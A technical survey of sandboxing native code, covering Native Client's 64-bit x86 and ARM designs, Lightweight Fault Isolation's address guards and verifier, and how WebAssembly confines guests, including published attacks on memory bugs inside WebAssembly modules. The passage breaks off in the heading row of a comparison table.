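The original Native Client could not run 64-bit programs because it relied on a kind of segmentation that x86 processors do not support in 64-bit mode. ARM processors have no equivalent. In 2010, Sehr, Muth and colleagues, in *Adapting Software Fault Isolation to Contemporary CPU Architectures*, presented versions for 64-bit x86 and ARM that confine memory accesses in software. They had doubted that this would be fast enough, because PittSFIeld's code had an overhead of about 25% when they ran it.

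The ARM version puts the guest in the lowest 1 GB of the address space. An address is in that range if its top two bits are zero, so a guard before each computed jump clears those two bits and the lowest four:

```
0x40010047 becomes 0x00010040
```

The verifier accepts only four-byte ARM instructions and rejects the shorter Thumb ones, so instructions cannot overlap. The code still needs 16-byte bundles to stop a jump from landing between a guard and the instruction it protects. Bundles also let programs keep constants among their code, as ARM programs often do. A bundle of constants must begin with an invalid instruction, so a guest that jumps there cannot execute them.

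Stores use a different guard, which tests the top two bits of the address. Most ARM instructions can be made conditional, so the store runs only if both bits are zero. An attempted write outside the region therefore usually has no effect. Masking the address would also have worked, but on the Cortex-A8 the store would have had to wait two cycles for the result.

The 64-bit x86 version couldn't use the lowest addresses, because some versions of Windows may keep trusted code or data there. It gives the guest a 4 GB region that starts at a multiple of 4 GB and reserves one register, `r15`, for the starting address. The design relies on a property of x86-64: an instruction that writes the lower 32 bits of a register sets the upper 32 bits to zero. Whatever the register held before, it then contains a number below 4 GB, and adding `r15` produces an address in the region. With a region that starts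 at 44 GB, or 0xB00000000, a computed jump works like this:

```
address from the guest      0x1234500010047
keep the lower 32 bits      0x00010047
AND 0xFFFFFFE0              0x00010040
add r15                     0xB00010040
```

Stores use the same method without the alignment mask, and an instruction the program needs anyway can often clear the upper bits. An x86 store can also multiply the register by up to eight and add a constant, which can move the address tens of gigabytes away. The runtime therefore leaves 40 GB unmapped on each side of the region. These are much larger versions of the 1993 guard zones, and they fit only in a 64-bit address space.

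| | 32-bit x86 | ARM | 64-bit x86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's memory | 1 GB | 1 GB | 4 GB |
| Bundle size | 32 bytes | 16 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Reserved registers | 0 of 8 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 16 |
| Reads confined | yes | no | optional |
| Store outside the region | trap | usually no effect | goes to an address inside |
| Jump outside the region | trap | goes to an address inside | goes to an address inside |

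The two new versions offered less protection because the measured designs did not confine reads. Sehr and colleagues considered this acceptable because the browser's cookies and other secrets were in a different process. According to Chromium's notes on the 64-bit version, the loader must therefore avoid putting anything sensitive in the guest's process.

Sehr and colleagues give the average overhead as under 5% on ARM and 7% on x86-64, although their detailed results for ARM average 5.2%. The ARM results ranged only from a 4% speed-up to an 11% slowdown. The x86-64 average is less informative because Native Client used 32-bit pointers on 64-bit processors, which makes data smaller, while the ordinary programs used for comparison had 64-bit pointers. The smaller data made the benchmark mcf run 43% faster in the sandbox, while vortex ran 43% slower. Without mcf, the average slowdown would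 have been about 14%. When Sehr and colleagues compared each program with the faster of its ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit versions, the average slowdown was 15%, and they called the x86-64 overhead unsatisfactory.

They attribute the difference between the processors partly to padding and returns. Code grew by about 20% on ARM and by 43% to 92% on x86-64. ARM processors still recognize a masked return as a return and predict its target, but x86 processors do not. Simpler x86 processors, which cannot reorder instructions to fill waiting time, did worse in some tests. The sandboxed gap benchmark ran 5% faster than the ordinary 64-bit version on a Core 2 and 42% slower on an Atom.

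### From Chrome's app store to retirement

Native Client reached Chrome's beta channel in August 2011 with version 14, according to *Native Client brings sandboxed native code to Chrome Web Store apps* (Stefansen, 2011). Guests could draw graphics, play sound, fetch web addresses and exchange messages with JavaScript through a set of interfaces called Pepper. Google allowed only Chrome Web Store apps to use Native Client because the programs contained instructions for a particular type of processor, and Google did not want them to spread across the web before it had a portable format.

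Developers had to supply a separate file for each processor they wanted to support. Google added ARM support to the development kit in January 2013, as Chromium Blog's *Native Client support on ARM* (2013) announced. Portable Native Client (PNaCl) followed in November. Sehr (2013) explained that its compiler turned C and C++ into a portable code similar to LLVM's internal format, which Chrome translated into instructions for the user's processor. Any website could use PNaCl, but only Chrome could run it directly. For other browsers, Google offered a JavaScript library that imitated the Pepper interfaces.

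One reason Google gave for retiring PNaCl was that other browsers did not support it. Nelson (2017) announced in *Goodbye PNaCl, Hello WebAssembly!* on May 30 that Google would concentrate on WebAssembly, which Chrome and Firefox already supported and which Edge and Safari had in preview versions. Nelson also wrote that few people used PNaCl. The announcement does not mention any security problem.

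Removal took much longer than planned. Nelson expected PNaCl support to be removed for ordinary websites in the first quarter of 2018. In November of that year, *Update on PNaCl support* (Schuff, 2018) moved the date to the second quarter of 2019, and Chromium's *WebAssembly Migration Guide* later gave the fourth quarter. From Chrome 76, websites had to register for a temporary exemption to keep using PNaCl, which Google scheduled to end around December 2019.

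Chrome's own apps and extensions kept Native Client for longer. Dunk's *PSA* (June 2023) said that Chrome 117 would end support for extensions that September on all systems except ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops. According to Google's *ChromeOS 132 Release Notes* (2025), consumer ChromeOS devices lost support after version 132, released in January 2025. Businesses and schools could keep it through version 138 in July, or until April 2026 on devices that received long-term support.

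In July 2025, Schuff (2025), in *[clang] [llvm] Remove Native Client support (PR #133661)*, reported that Chromium no longer contained Native Client and that LLVM could drop support for it too. Schuff proposed asking separately about LLVM's support for bundles, which is not tied to Native Client, because one or two other projects might still depend on that support.

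## Sandboxing native code on 64-bit processors with Lightweight Fault Isolation

Google replaced Native Client with WebAssembly, which relies on a trusted compiler to produce safe machine code. In 2024, Yedidia introduced Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), a sandbox first built for ARM64 that checks the machine code itself, as Native Client did.

Yedidia blames the industry's move away from this approach on the need to modify large compilers, the irregularity of x86 instructions, and the lack of complete machine-readable descriptions of processors. ARM64 avoids much of this trouble. Its instructions all have the same length, so code cannot jump to one hidden inside another. Arm also publishes a formal description of the whole instruction set, from which Yedidia generated most of a disassembler and a list of the instructions that jump, access memory or change registers. By then Apple's computers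 and many cloud servers used ARM64 processors, and 64-bit address spaces had room for thousands of large sandbox regions.

The first version of LFI also worked with an unmodified compiler. About 1,500 lines of code inserted the guards into the compiler's assembly output.

### Replacing the upper half of an address

Each LFI guest has a region of 4 GiB, or 2³² bytes, that starts at a multiple of 4 GiB. The lower 32 bits of the starting address, called the base, are therefore all zero, and every address in the region has the same upper bits as the base. LFI keeps the base in a reserved register, `x27` in the current version. One ARM64 instruction can then force any address into the region:

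```
add x28, x27, w1, uxtw
```

Here `w1` means the lower 32 bits of register `x1`, and `uxtw` tells the processor to treat the missing upper bits as zeros. The instruction adds this number to the base and puts the result in `x28`. Suppose the base is 0x500000000 and the guest tries to use the pointer 0x912345678:

```
pointer from the guest      0x912345678
keep the lower 32 bits       0x12345678
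add the base 0x500000000    0x512345678
```

If the pointer had already been 0x512345678, the guard would have left it unchanged. Native Client used the same arithmetic on 64-bit x86.

The register `x28` is also reserved, and it must always hold an address in the region. A load from the address in `x1` becomes:

```
add x28, x27, w1, uxtw
ldr x0, [x28]
```

As in the 1993 scheme, a guest that skips the guard by jumping straight to the load still uses a safe address, because `x28` holds one from an earlier guard. Native Client's ARM version needed bundles to stop such jumps. LFI uses neither bundles nor padding. Its guards enlarged the code of the SPEC 2017 benchmark programs by 12.9% on average.

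LLVM's documentation gives the current registers and their rules:

| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| `x27` | base of the region, which the guest never changes |
| `x28` | always an address in the region |
| `sp` (stack pointer) | always an address in the region |
| `x30` (return address) | always an address in the region |
| `x26` | temporary values for the inserted code |
| `x25` | address of a block of data that the runtime keeps for each thread |

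LFI uses `sp` as the stack pointer and `x30` for return addresses, as ARM64 programs already do, so it takes only four registers away from the compiler. Handwritten assembly is unlikely to use those four.

Guards use only the lower half of a pointer, so the runtime can copy a running guest into a different region and its old pointers will still work. Yedidia used this to support `fork`, the Unix operation that duplicates a running program, without creating a new process. That version stored pointers as 32-bit offsets, but the current one stores full 64-bit addresses so that the host and guest can share pointers to data in the guest's region.

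### Guards that take no extra time

The guard takes two processor cycles on Apple's and Arm's designs. Many ARM64 loads and stores can do the same addition themselves, which makes a separate guard unnecessary:

```
ldr x0, [x27, w1, uxtw]
```

According to the processor documentation Yedidia consulted, this is as fast as an ordinary load. When Yedidia turned on LFI's optimizations one at a time, this one reduced the overhead by far the most.

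Some accesses still need an extra instruction. A load that adds a constant to a register, for example to reach a field in a record, cannot also add the base. Instructions that load or store two registers at once have no guarded form, and neither do atomic instructions, which read and change memory in one indivisible step.

Programs often read or write several fields of the same record in a row. One guard is then enough:

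```
add x28, x27, w1, uxtw
str x0, [x28, #8]
str x0, [x28, #16]
str x0, [x28, #24]
```

Earlier tools that removed repeated guards had to restrict the guest's jumps more tightly so that the guest could not skip the remaining guard. LFI avoids this restriction by keeping the guarded address in a reserved register. Yedidia found that removing repeated guards cut the overhead by about another 1.5%. LLVM's version removes them only within a run of instructions that contains no jumps, and it does not yet move guards out of loops.

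### Stack pointers and return addresses

Like the 1993 scheme, LFI guards the stack pointer only when it changes. To reserve 64 bytes on the stack, a guest runs:

```
sub x26, sp, #64
add sp, x27, w26, uxtw
```

The 2024 version also kept the 1993 scheme's exception for small changes to the stack pointer. There, it covers changes of less than 1,024 bytes if the guest accesses the stack before the next jump. LLVM's version does not yet include this exception.

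A function call on ARM64 puts the return address in `x30`. A function that calls others has to save this address on the stack and load it back before returning. A bug or another thread could change the saved address, so LFI adds a guard after the load. Functions that never save `x30` need no guard. The return instruction stays the same, whereas Native Client had to ban x86's `ret`.

Some Arm processors can also sign return addresses to detect tampering. They store the signature in the address's upper bits, which a guard would erase, so LLVM places the guard after the signature check. Some of these processors respond to a failed check only by altering the address, and the guard erases that alteration too. The guest remains confined on these processors, but signing no longer protects its return addresses.

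### Room for 65,000 guests

Programs on typical ARM64 machines have a 48-bit address space, which can hold 65,536 regions of 4 GiB (2³² bytes), though the runtime may need one for itself. By Yedidia's count, Native Client's 64-bit x86 design used 44 GiB per guest and would have fitted fewer than 3,000 guests, and in practice it never ran more than one in a process.

LFI can place its regions side by side because ARM64 instructions can reach only a short way past a guarded address. The constant offset in a load or store is at most 32 KiB, so the 2024 version left 48 KiB unmapped at each end of a region. Jumps with a fixed target can go up to 128 MiB, so LFI puts no code in the last 128 MiB of a region to keep one guest's jumps from reaching its neighbour's code.

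### One pass through the code

Before a guest runs, LFI's verifier reads its machine code once from start to finish. It checks that:

- every instruction is on a list of permitted ones, which excludes system calls;
- every load, store and computed jump uses a register that always holds a safe address, or a form that includes the guard;
- the guest changes reserved registers only in permitted ways.

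It accepts `add x28, x27, w0, uxtw`, for example, but rejects `mov x28, x0`, which would copy an unchecked address into `x28`.

The runtime gives the reserved registers valid values when it starts the guest. If they are valid before a permitted instruction runs, that instruction cannot reach outside the region and leaves the registers valid. The same is true of whichever instruction runs next, so the verifier can check each instruction separately, without working out where jumps might go. The exceptions are a few short sequences that it has to check together, such as the two instructions that call the runtime.

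As with Native Client, the host must trust the verifier but not the compiler, because the verifier rejects any program with a missing guard. A compiler bug that only makes the program compute wrong results cannot damage anything outside the guest's region. Yedidia wrote in 2024 that the verifier, which includes a disassembler, relied on more outside code than he would have liked. Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025) later proved, in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, that programs the verifier accepts cannot read or write outside their region.

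The 2024 verifier checked about 34 MB of code per second on a MacBook Air, while a widely used WebAssembly validator checked 3 MB per second on the same machine. In 2025, Yedidia and Garfinkel reported a speed of more than 500 MiB per second.

### Bundles and segment registers on x86-64

On x86-64, LFI still needs bundles because instructions vary in length. It uses Native Client's 32-byte bundles and nearly the same masking sequence for computed jumps and returns, with the sandbox's base address in register `r14` instead of `r15`.

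For memory accesses, LFI uses a leftover from the segmentation that protected Native Client's 32-bit guests. In 64-bit mode, x86 processors no longer check segment limits, but they can still add the starting address of a segment to a memory address. Two segment registers, `fs` and `gs`, keep this ability. Linux uses `fs` for data that belongs to each thread and leaves `gs` free. Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Segue & ColorGuard*, showed how a sandbox can use `gs` to hold its base, a technique they call Segue. A store to the address in `rdi` changes as follows:

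```
movq %rax, (%rdi)         before
movq %rax, %gs:(%edi)     after
```

`edi` is the lower 32 bits of `rdi`. The processor adds them to the base in `gs`, so this one instruction both guards the address and performs the store. Without Segue, x86-64 needs a separate instruction to clear the upper bits, and the base takes up an ordinary register. On an Intel i9-13900KS, Segue cut LFI's average overhead on SPEC 2017 from 17.4% to 9.4%.

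Segue also helps WebAssembly, which has to add a base to each address. When Narayan and colleagues tested Firefox's font library, page layout took 264 milliseconds without a sandbox, 356 with the WebAssembly sandbox, and 287 with Segue added. Segue does not always help, because it makes instructions longer and can interfere with other optimizations. In one WebAssembly compiler, it slowed two small benchmarks by 36% and 49% until the researchers used it only for loads. On Windows, where `gs` is not available, LFI has to use ordinary registers.

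Some x86 processors also offer memory protection keys. The operating system labels each page with one of 16 keys, and a program can quickly change which keys the current thread may use. The hardware can then confine reads and writes, leaving LFI to confine jumps and stop the guest from changing which keys it may use. A reviewer of the proposal to add LFI to LLVM, who had tried protection keys in a WebAssembly runtime, reported conflicts with the standard C library, slow key changes and too few keys. Narayan and colleagues found that changing keys added about 20 nanoseconds to each switch between a WebAssembly guest and its host.

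### How much LFI slows programs

Yedidia and colleagues measured these average slowdowns on SPEC 2017:

| Processor | Reads, writes and jumps confined | Writes and jumps | Jumps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M2 (ARM64) | 6.9% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| AMD Ryzen 9 7950X (x86-64) | 7.1% | 5.5% | 4.4% |

Most of the overhead comes from confining reads on ARM64 but from bundles on x86-64, so leaving reads unconfined reduces it much less on x86-64.

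In Yedidia's earlier tests of 14 C and C++ programs on an Apple M1, full confinement slowed programs by 6.4% on average, but it slowed the Go-playing program leela by 17%. Yedidia ran both the sandboxed and unsandboxed versions inside LFI's runtime, which handles some system calls faster than Linux does, so the results measure only the slowdown from the guards. If the unsandboxed versions had run directly on Linux, the gcc benchmark would have been faster in the sandbox than outside it.

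Media codecs gave similar results on a Pixel 9 phone. Decoding audio with libopus took 10.8% longer with full confinement and 2.9% longer with only writes and jumps confined. For the video decoder dav1d, the figures were 6.6% and 1.9%. The overhead was higher on the phone's small, slow processor cores.

If a sandbox confines only writes and jumps, a guest can read the rest of the process, including other guests' data. The 1.6% figure therefore applies only where the process holds nothing the guest must not see, or where the guest cannot pass on what it reads.

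Sharma, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Mohabi*, accepted this limitation when they put Firefox's JavaScript engine in a sandbox derived from LFI. Firefox already runs different websites in different processes, so another site's secrets should not be in a compromised engine's process. The engine needed more than 4 GiB of memory, so the sandbox could not confine addresses by keeping only their lower 32 bits. Their prototype masks addresses to fit a 256 GiB region and adds the region's base address.

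On an Intel i9-13900K, this version slowed SPEC 2017 programs by 5.9% with only writes and jumps confined. With a 4 GiB region and reads confined as well, the overhead was 6.6%, compared with 22.3% for Native Client on the same programs. Sandboxing the full Firefox browser lowered its score on Speedometer, a benchmark that imitates people using web applications, by 24%. Confining function returns caused the largest share of that drop. By comparison, turning off Firefox's just-in-time compilers, a protection some browsers offer, lowered the score by 53%.

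Sharma and colleagues had changed the engine's compilers to mask all computed jumps, but during development the verifier found some that bypassed the modified code and had no mask.

### LFI and WebAssembly on the same programs

Yedidia compared LFI with three WebAssembly engines on seven SPEC 2017 programs. The other seven programs in his set would not run under WebAssembly because it lacked support for features such as C++ exceptions. Wasmtime uses the Cranelift compiler, while WAMR and Wasm2c use LLVM. Wasm2c first translates WebAssembly into C. All three engines compiled the programs in advance and used guard pages instead of checking each address. The table shows average slowdowns relative to native code.

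| System | Google cloud server (ARM64) | Apple M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime | 47.0% | 67.1% |
| Wasm2c | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Wasm2c without trap barriers | 21.5% | 20.8% |
| The same, with the base in a reserved register | 16.5% | 15.7% |
| WAMR | 22.3% | 18.2% |
| LFI | 7.3% | 6.4% |

The third row shows how much WebAssembly's rules affect overhead. The standard requires every access outside linear memory to trap. An optimizing C compiler would normally delete a load whose result the program never uses, which would also remove the trap, so Wasm2c adds barriers to prevent this. Removing the barriers cut Wasm2c's overhead by almost half, but the result no longer followed the standard. WAMR also omits such barriers.

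These figures are consistent with the developers' later claim that LFI reduces overhead by a factor of 3 to 10. The lower end comes from engines that do not fully follow the standard, and the best modified version of Wasm2c had only about two and a half times LFI's overhead. WebAssembly also checks that a function called through a pointer has the expected type, so some of its extra time goes to a protection that LFI lacks. LFI's own developer ran the tests, on engine versions from 2023, and the engines may have improved since. Segue would not change these results, because it works only on x86-64.

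### Which one suits native libraries

LFI's developers argue against using WebAssembly for existing libraries partly because it is slower, but also because it cannot include assembly written for a particular processor and supports only some of the SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once. Codecs depend on both. Yedidia and Garfinkel counted 234,001 lines of assembly in dav1d, or 85% of its code. LFI can sandbox dav1d without changes to its source because LFI adds its guards after compilation, when all the code is in assembly.

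WebAssembly usually uses 32-bit pointers, so a data structure can have a different layout in the guest than in the 64-bit host. WebAssembly programs need a special version of the C library, and many debuggers and profilers for native code do not work with them. LFI keeps native data layouts and works with ordinary tools.

WebAssembly requires precise traps, so it can't use LFI's main technique, a guard that replaces the upper bits of an address. The guard lets a program that uses a bad address continue with the wrong data, whereas WebAssembly has to stop it. Stopping is better for a developer looking for a bug, or for a service that needs a program to behave identically on every machine. The difference is smaller for security, because neither system traps on a bad address that falls inside the guest's own memory.

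WebAssembly's main advantage is portability. One module can run on any processor that has an engine, while a developer has to build an LFI guest separately for ARM64 and x86-64. WebAssembly also has a published standard and several independent engines, and is much more widely used. Firefox has used it on all platforms since 2021 to sandbox libraries for fonts, spell checking and other tasks, for about 200 million users. Yedidia and Garfinkel do not dispute these strengths, and present WebAssembly as a good choice for the web and LFI as a good choice for libraries. Their argument for LFI is convincing for a codec full of assembly that runs on one known type of processor, but much weaker for a small parser written in plain C, where WebAssembly's slowdown may not matter.

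### LFI in LLVM and Android

In 2024, Yedidia argued against building LFI into LLVM because of the maintenance work involved. A year later, he and colleagues at Google and elsewhere proposed building it into LLVM, with about 4,000 lines of new code for ARM64. They based the design on an assembler that Google had maintained for Native Client. The guards still go in at the last step, so they also cover handwritten assembly.

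The x86-64 version took longer, partly because LLVM had just removed its support for bundles. One reviewer doubted that such a specialized feature was worth the added complexity, and suggested sending computed jumps through tables of permitted targets instead. LFI's developers wrote a new implementation of bundles.

The documentation for LLVM 22.1 covers only ARM64, while that for LLVM 23.1 lists targets for both processors. A listed target is not necessarily a working sandbox, however. In September 2026, LLVM's documentation described x86-64 rewrites for system calls and for access to each thread's own data. It marked four others as not implemented:

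- jumps, calls and returns;
- ordinary memory accesses;
- string instructions, which copy or compare blocks of memory;
- changes to the stack pointer.

By November, LLVM had added the rewrites for jumps, calls and returns, but not the other three. LLVM's own x86-64 target therefore cannot yet keep a guest's reads and writes inside its region. The x86-64 measurements come from versions that the researchers maintain separately.

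Google's interest in LFI comes largely from Android, where running codecs in a separate process is safer but slower. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android 16 even better at streaming music* (2025) reported that Android 16 lets codecs run inside an app's own process, which saves power but exposes the app to attacks through codec bugs. An in-process sandbox could reduce that risk. In October 2025, LFI's developers said it was coming soon to Android and they wanted to start with codecs, image libraries, parsers and compression libraries.

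Android 17's source code includes the *LFI Runtime* and the *LFI Verifier*, which can check code for ARM64 and x86-64. It also includes *LFI Bind*, which generates the code for calling a sandboxed library, and the *RLBox LFI Sandbox Integration*, which connects LFI to the framework Firefox uses for its sandboxed libraries. Android's descriptions of the runtime, verifier and binding tool do not name any codec or other component that runs in an LFI sandbox. Code in the source tree is not necessarily used on phones, so its presence does not show that Android 17 confines anything with LFI.

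## WebAssembly confines code by language rules and compilation

A WebAssembly engine, the program that loads and runs WebAssembly guests, receives code in a portable language, checks it against the language's rules, and then compiles it. Native Client and LFI instead check a guest's machine code. Haas and colleagues published WebAssembly's design in 2017, and Rossberg (2025) announced the current standard, WebAssembly 3.0, on September 17, 2025. Version 3.0 adds features but keeps the basic design.

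### Modules, memory and calls

A WebAssembly program comes as a module, a file that contains functions, global variables, tables and memories. The module also lists its imports, which the host must supply before the program can run, and its exports, which the host may use. The program can access things beyond the module only through its imports. Outside browsers, a standard set of imports called WASI gives programs access to files and other system services.

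Instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and push their results onto it. The original language has four value types: 32-bit and 64-bit integers (`i32` and `i64`) and 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers (`f32` and `f64`). It has no pointer type, so a C pointer becomes an `i32`.

That number is a position in linear memory, which starts at address zero and which the guest can extend in pages of 64 KiB. An access past the current end traps. The guest's code, its function table and the engine's own data all lie outside linear memory, and the guest has no address for any of them.

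WebAssembly keeps return addresses on a separate call stack that no instruction can read or write by address, so the compiler does not need to guard them the way LFI does.

A WebAssembly function consists of nested blocks, and a branch can only leave a block that surrounds it or go back to the start of a surrounding loop. The instruction `br 0` targets the innermost block, `br 1` the next one out, and so on. When a program has to choose a destination at run time, `br_table` picks from a fixed list of surrounding blocks. A guest therefore cannot jump into the middle of an instruction or past a check, whereas Native Client needed bundles to prevent such jumps.

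C programs also call functions through pointers. In WebAssembly, such a pointer is an index into a table of functions, and the instruction `call_indirect` states the type of function it expects. The engine then does the following:

1. Take the index from the stack.
2. Trap if the index is past the end of the table or the entry is empty.
3. Trap if the function's type differs from the expected one.
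4. Call the function.

The table is outside linear memory, so an ordinary store cannot change it. A faulty store can still change an index that the program has saved in linear memory, so that the next call using that index goes to a different function of the same type.

### Type-checking five instructions

This function takes the addresses of two records, `$a` and `$b`, and adds the numbers stored eight bytes into each:

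```
(func (param $a i32) (param $b i32) (result i32)
  local.get $a
  i32.load offset=8
  local.get $b
  i32.load offset=8
  i32.add)
```

Wasm validation goes through the instructions in order and keeps track of the types on the stack, without knowing the values:

| Instruction | Takes from the stack | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `local.get $a` | nothing | `i32` |
| `i32.load offset=8` | an `i32` address | `i32` |
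| `local.get $b` | nothing | `i32`, `i32` |
| `i32.load offset=8` | an `i32` address | `i32`, `i32` |
| `i32.add` | two `i32` numbers | `i32` |

The function ends with one `i32` on the stack, as its first line promises, so it passes.

If the fourth instruction were `f32.load offset=8` instead, it would still be legal there, because it also takes an `i32` address. But it would push an `f32`, leaving the stack with an `i32` and an `f32`. The next instruction, `i32.add`, needs two `i32` numbers, so the engine would reject the whole module before running any of it.

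Branches follow the same rule. Each block declares the types of the values it takes and leaves, and a branch must supply the types its destination expects. A validator can therefore check code in one pass, even if the code has loops. Haas and colleagues measured validation speeds of 75 to 150 MB per second in browser engines. This is far faster than Yedidia's figure for another validator, but the programs and machines were different.

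Type checking does not determine whether an address is in range, so the function would still be valid with `offset=4000000000`. Haas and colleagues proved that a valid program either finishes with results of the declared types, traps, or runs forever. For memory accesses, this guarantee depends on the engine trapping at run time whenever an address is out of range.

### One load in machine code

Suppose the engine has put the guest's linear memory at machine address 0x500000000, called the base, and the guest has one page of 64 KiB. If `$a` is 0x1000, the first load should read four bytes at 0x500001008. The simplest translation checks the range first:

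```
end = address + 8 + 4
trap if end > current memory size
value = 4 bytes at base + address + 8
```

The engine has to do the first addition with more than 32 bits, because otherwise a very large address would wrap around to a small number and pass the check. According to the tuning guide for Wasmtime, a widely used engine outside browsers, explicit checks slow code by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8.

On 64-bit machines, engines can usually leave the check out. The address and the constant offset are both unsigned 32-bit numbers, so their sum is at most 2 × (2³² − 1), or two bytes less than 8 GiB. Haas and colleagues describe an engine that reserves 8 GiB of address space for each memory and makes all of it inaccessible except the part the guest currently has. Reserving addresses uses up no physical memory. The load then takes one x86-64 instruction:

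```
movl 8(%rbx,%rdi), %eax
```

Here `rbx` holds the base and `rdi` holds the guest's address, with its upper 32 bits set to zero. The processor adds the two registers and the constant 8.

If a hostile guest passes 0xFFFFFFFF as `$a`, the load goes to 0x600000007, just past the first 4 GiB of the reservation, where the pages are inaccessible. The processor faults, the operating system notifies the process, and the engine's handler turns the fault into a trap.

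A load that starts at the highest possible address can extend a few bytes past 8 GiB. Comments in Firefox's source code describe extra guard space for such accesses.

Current engines often reserve less than 8 GiB because programs rarely use large constant offsets. On 64-bit machines, Wasmtime by default reserves 4 GiB for the memory and adds 32 MiB of guard pages. It inserts an explicit check only where the constant offset is too large for the guard. Firefox uses the same method when it has plenty of address space. It chooses one strategy for all memories when the process starts, because compiled code depends on that choice and may later run with a memory from another module.

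Some situations still require explicit checks. A 32-bit machine does not have enough address space to reserve. Some hosts cannot handle faults or have fault handling turned off. Wasmtime also supports memories whose size is not a multiple of the hardware's page size, and guard pages cannot mark the exact end of these memories.

### Why 64-bit memories are slower

WebAssembly 3.0 allows 64-bit addresses, which let a guest use more than 4 GiB of memory. A 64-bit address can point anywhere in the process, so no reservation is large enough to catch every out-of-bounds address. Firefox always uses explicit bounds checks for these memories. *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025), from the team behind SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript and WebAssembly engine, also explains that the reservation used to optimize 32-bit memories does not work for 64-bit ones.

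Guard pages still reduce the number of checks. If a program reads from `x + 8` and `x + 16`, and at least 4 KiB of guard pages follow the memory, Wasmtime has to check only `x`, because once `x` passes the check, each read falls either in the memory or in the guard.

In lth's *[exploration] Faster mem64 bounds checking*, a Firefox developer timed a simple text search with both kinds of memory. The 32-bit version was about 17% faster. The engine already loaded the memory's size outside the loop, so most of the slowdown seemed to come from the comparison and branch that remained inside it. The test covered one small program on one machine, and programs that access memory less often should slow down less.

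Chromium's 2024 source code for V8 includes an option to use guard regions for 64-bit memories too. The option reserves up to twice the size of the largest memory V8 allows. A 64-bit address can lie beyond that reservation, so the guard region alone cannot confine the guest.

### Choosing a compiler

An engine's compiler affects both the guest's speed and how much code the host must trust. The percentages below come from Yedidia's SPEC 2017 tests, and the line counts are also Yedidia's.

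| Route | Method | Slowdown against native code | Compiler code to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winch, in Wasmtime | compiles quickly, with little optimization | greater than with Cranelift | a simple compiler |
| Cranelift, in Wasmtime | optimizes the code, but compiles more slowly | 47% to 67% | about 200,000 lines |
| WAMR | uses LLVM | 18% to 22% | more than 2 million lines |
| wasm2c | translates the module into C for an ordinary C compiler | 38% to 41% | the translator and the C compiler, in these tests LLVM |
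| Browser engines | compile quickly at first, then optimize | not in these tests | the browser's WebAssembly compilers |

The speeds are not a pure comparison of compilers, because WAMR leaves out the trap barriers that slow wasm2c.

Browser engines have to start programs quickly and run them fast. Firefox has a baseline compiler that produces machine code in the same pass as validation, while an optimizing compiler compiles the module in the background. Both compilers belong to the trusted computing base. Browsers also reuse the optimizing compilers they built for JavaScript, so WebAssembly and JavaScript can share bugs as well as improvements. Functions can be compiled separately, and Haas and colleagues found that V8 and Firefox compiled modules five to six times as fast with eight threads.

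In 2017 tests of V8 and Firefox on PolyBenchC, a set of small numerical programs, seven programs ran within 10% of native speed, and nearly all took less than twice as long as native code. These programs put less strain on a compiler than the larger SPEC programs do.

A host that runs untrusted modules has reason to accept Cranelift's slower code because the compiler is smaller, but line count is only a rough guide to how many dangerous bugs a compiler has. Winch optimizes less, so fewer things can go wrong. With wasm2c, the host relies on a C compiler that treats the sandbox's checks as ordinary code.

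With any of these choices, **Wasm validation checks only the module, not the machine code that the compiler produces from it.** The function above is valid even if the compiler translates its loads incorrectly. If a compiler bug left stray bits in the upper half of `rdi`, the `movl` instruction could read the host's memory. A Mozilla test for Firefox covers a similar bug, in which the check on a 64-bit memory ignored the upper half of the address.

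### Memory bugs inside the guest

WebAssembly's rules protect a guest much less from its own memory bugs. The engine protects return addresses and simple local variables. But strings, arrays and any variable whose address the program uses have to go into linear memory, so C compilers build a second stack there. In 2020, Lehmann and colleagues examined 26 WebAssembly programs with 98,924 functions in total and found that a third of the functions kept data on this second stack.

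Native programs protect such data in several ways. Compilers place a random value, called a stack canary, after a buffer. The function checks the canary before it returns and stops the program if an overflow has changed it. Operating systems also place the stack and heap at random addresses, which makes them harder to find. WebAssembly programs had neither defence in 2020, and also lacked the read-only constants and unmapped gaps of native programs.

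Some modules also had weak memory allocators, the code behind C's `malloc` and `free`. Each module has to include its own allocator, and developers sometimes choose a small one to reduce the download size. Lehmann and colleagues found that two small allocators, emmalloc and wee_alloc, did not protect their bookkeeping data. An attacker who overflowed a buffer on the heap could corrupt this data so that the next `free` wrote a chosen value to a chosen address.

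They then built three complete attacks. The first used a real bug in version 1.6.35 of the image library libpng. A web page converted a user's image with libpng and displayed the result by passing an HTML image tag to the browser function `document.write`. A malicious image overflowed a stack buffer into the heap, where it replaced the tag with a script. The browser then ran the script as part of the page. In a native program, a stack canary would have stopped the attack.

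The second attack was on a server that used Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers. The sample program recorded whether a customer was happy by calling one of two logging functions through a pointer. The attacker used a heap overflow to point it to `exec`, which runs shell commands. The logging functions took a customer number and `exec` took the address of some text, but WebAssembly represents both as `i32`, so the call passed the type check. The attacker supplied the address of a malicious command as the customer number.

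For the third, Lehmann and colleagues wrote a program for Wasmtime that added a fixed sentence to a fixed file. An overflow replaced the file name, the sentence and the mode in which the program opened the file. The attacker could then write anything to any file the program was allowed to open. A native program would have kept all three in read-only memory.

The last two programs contained deliberate bugs, so the attacks show what is possible but not how often real programs are vulnerable. None of the three attacks broke out of the WebAssembly engine. They did harm through functions the host had given the guest.

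### How much the typed table restricts an attacker

Lehmann and colleagues also measured how far an attacker could redirect calls. Nine of their 26 programs came from deployed products, such as Figma and a 1Password browser extension, and the other 17 came from SPEC CPU 2017. About 10% of call instructions used the function table. Across all the programs, 48% of functions were possible targets of a call whose index came directly from linear memory. An attacker would still need a bug that let them overwrite the index, and a target function that did something useful to them.

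The type check divides possible targets into groups, and a corrupted index can only lead to another function in the same group. Native compilers can add similar checks, known as control-flow integrity. The table compares WebAssembly with MCFI, a research system for native code:

| Program | Groups, MCFI | Groups, WebAssembly | Largest group, MCFI | Largest group, WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
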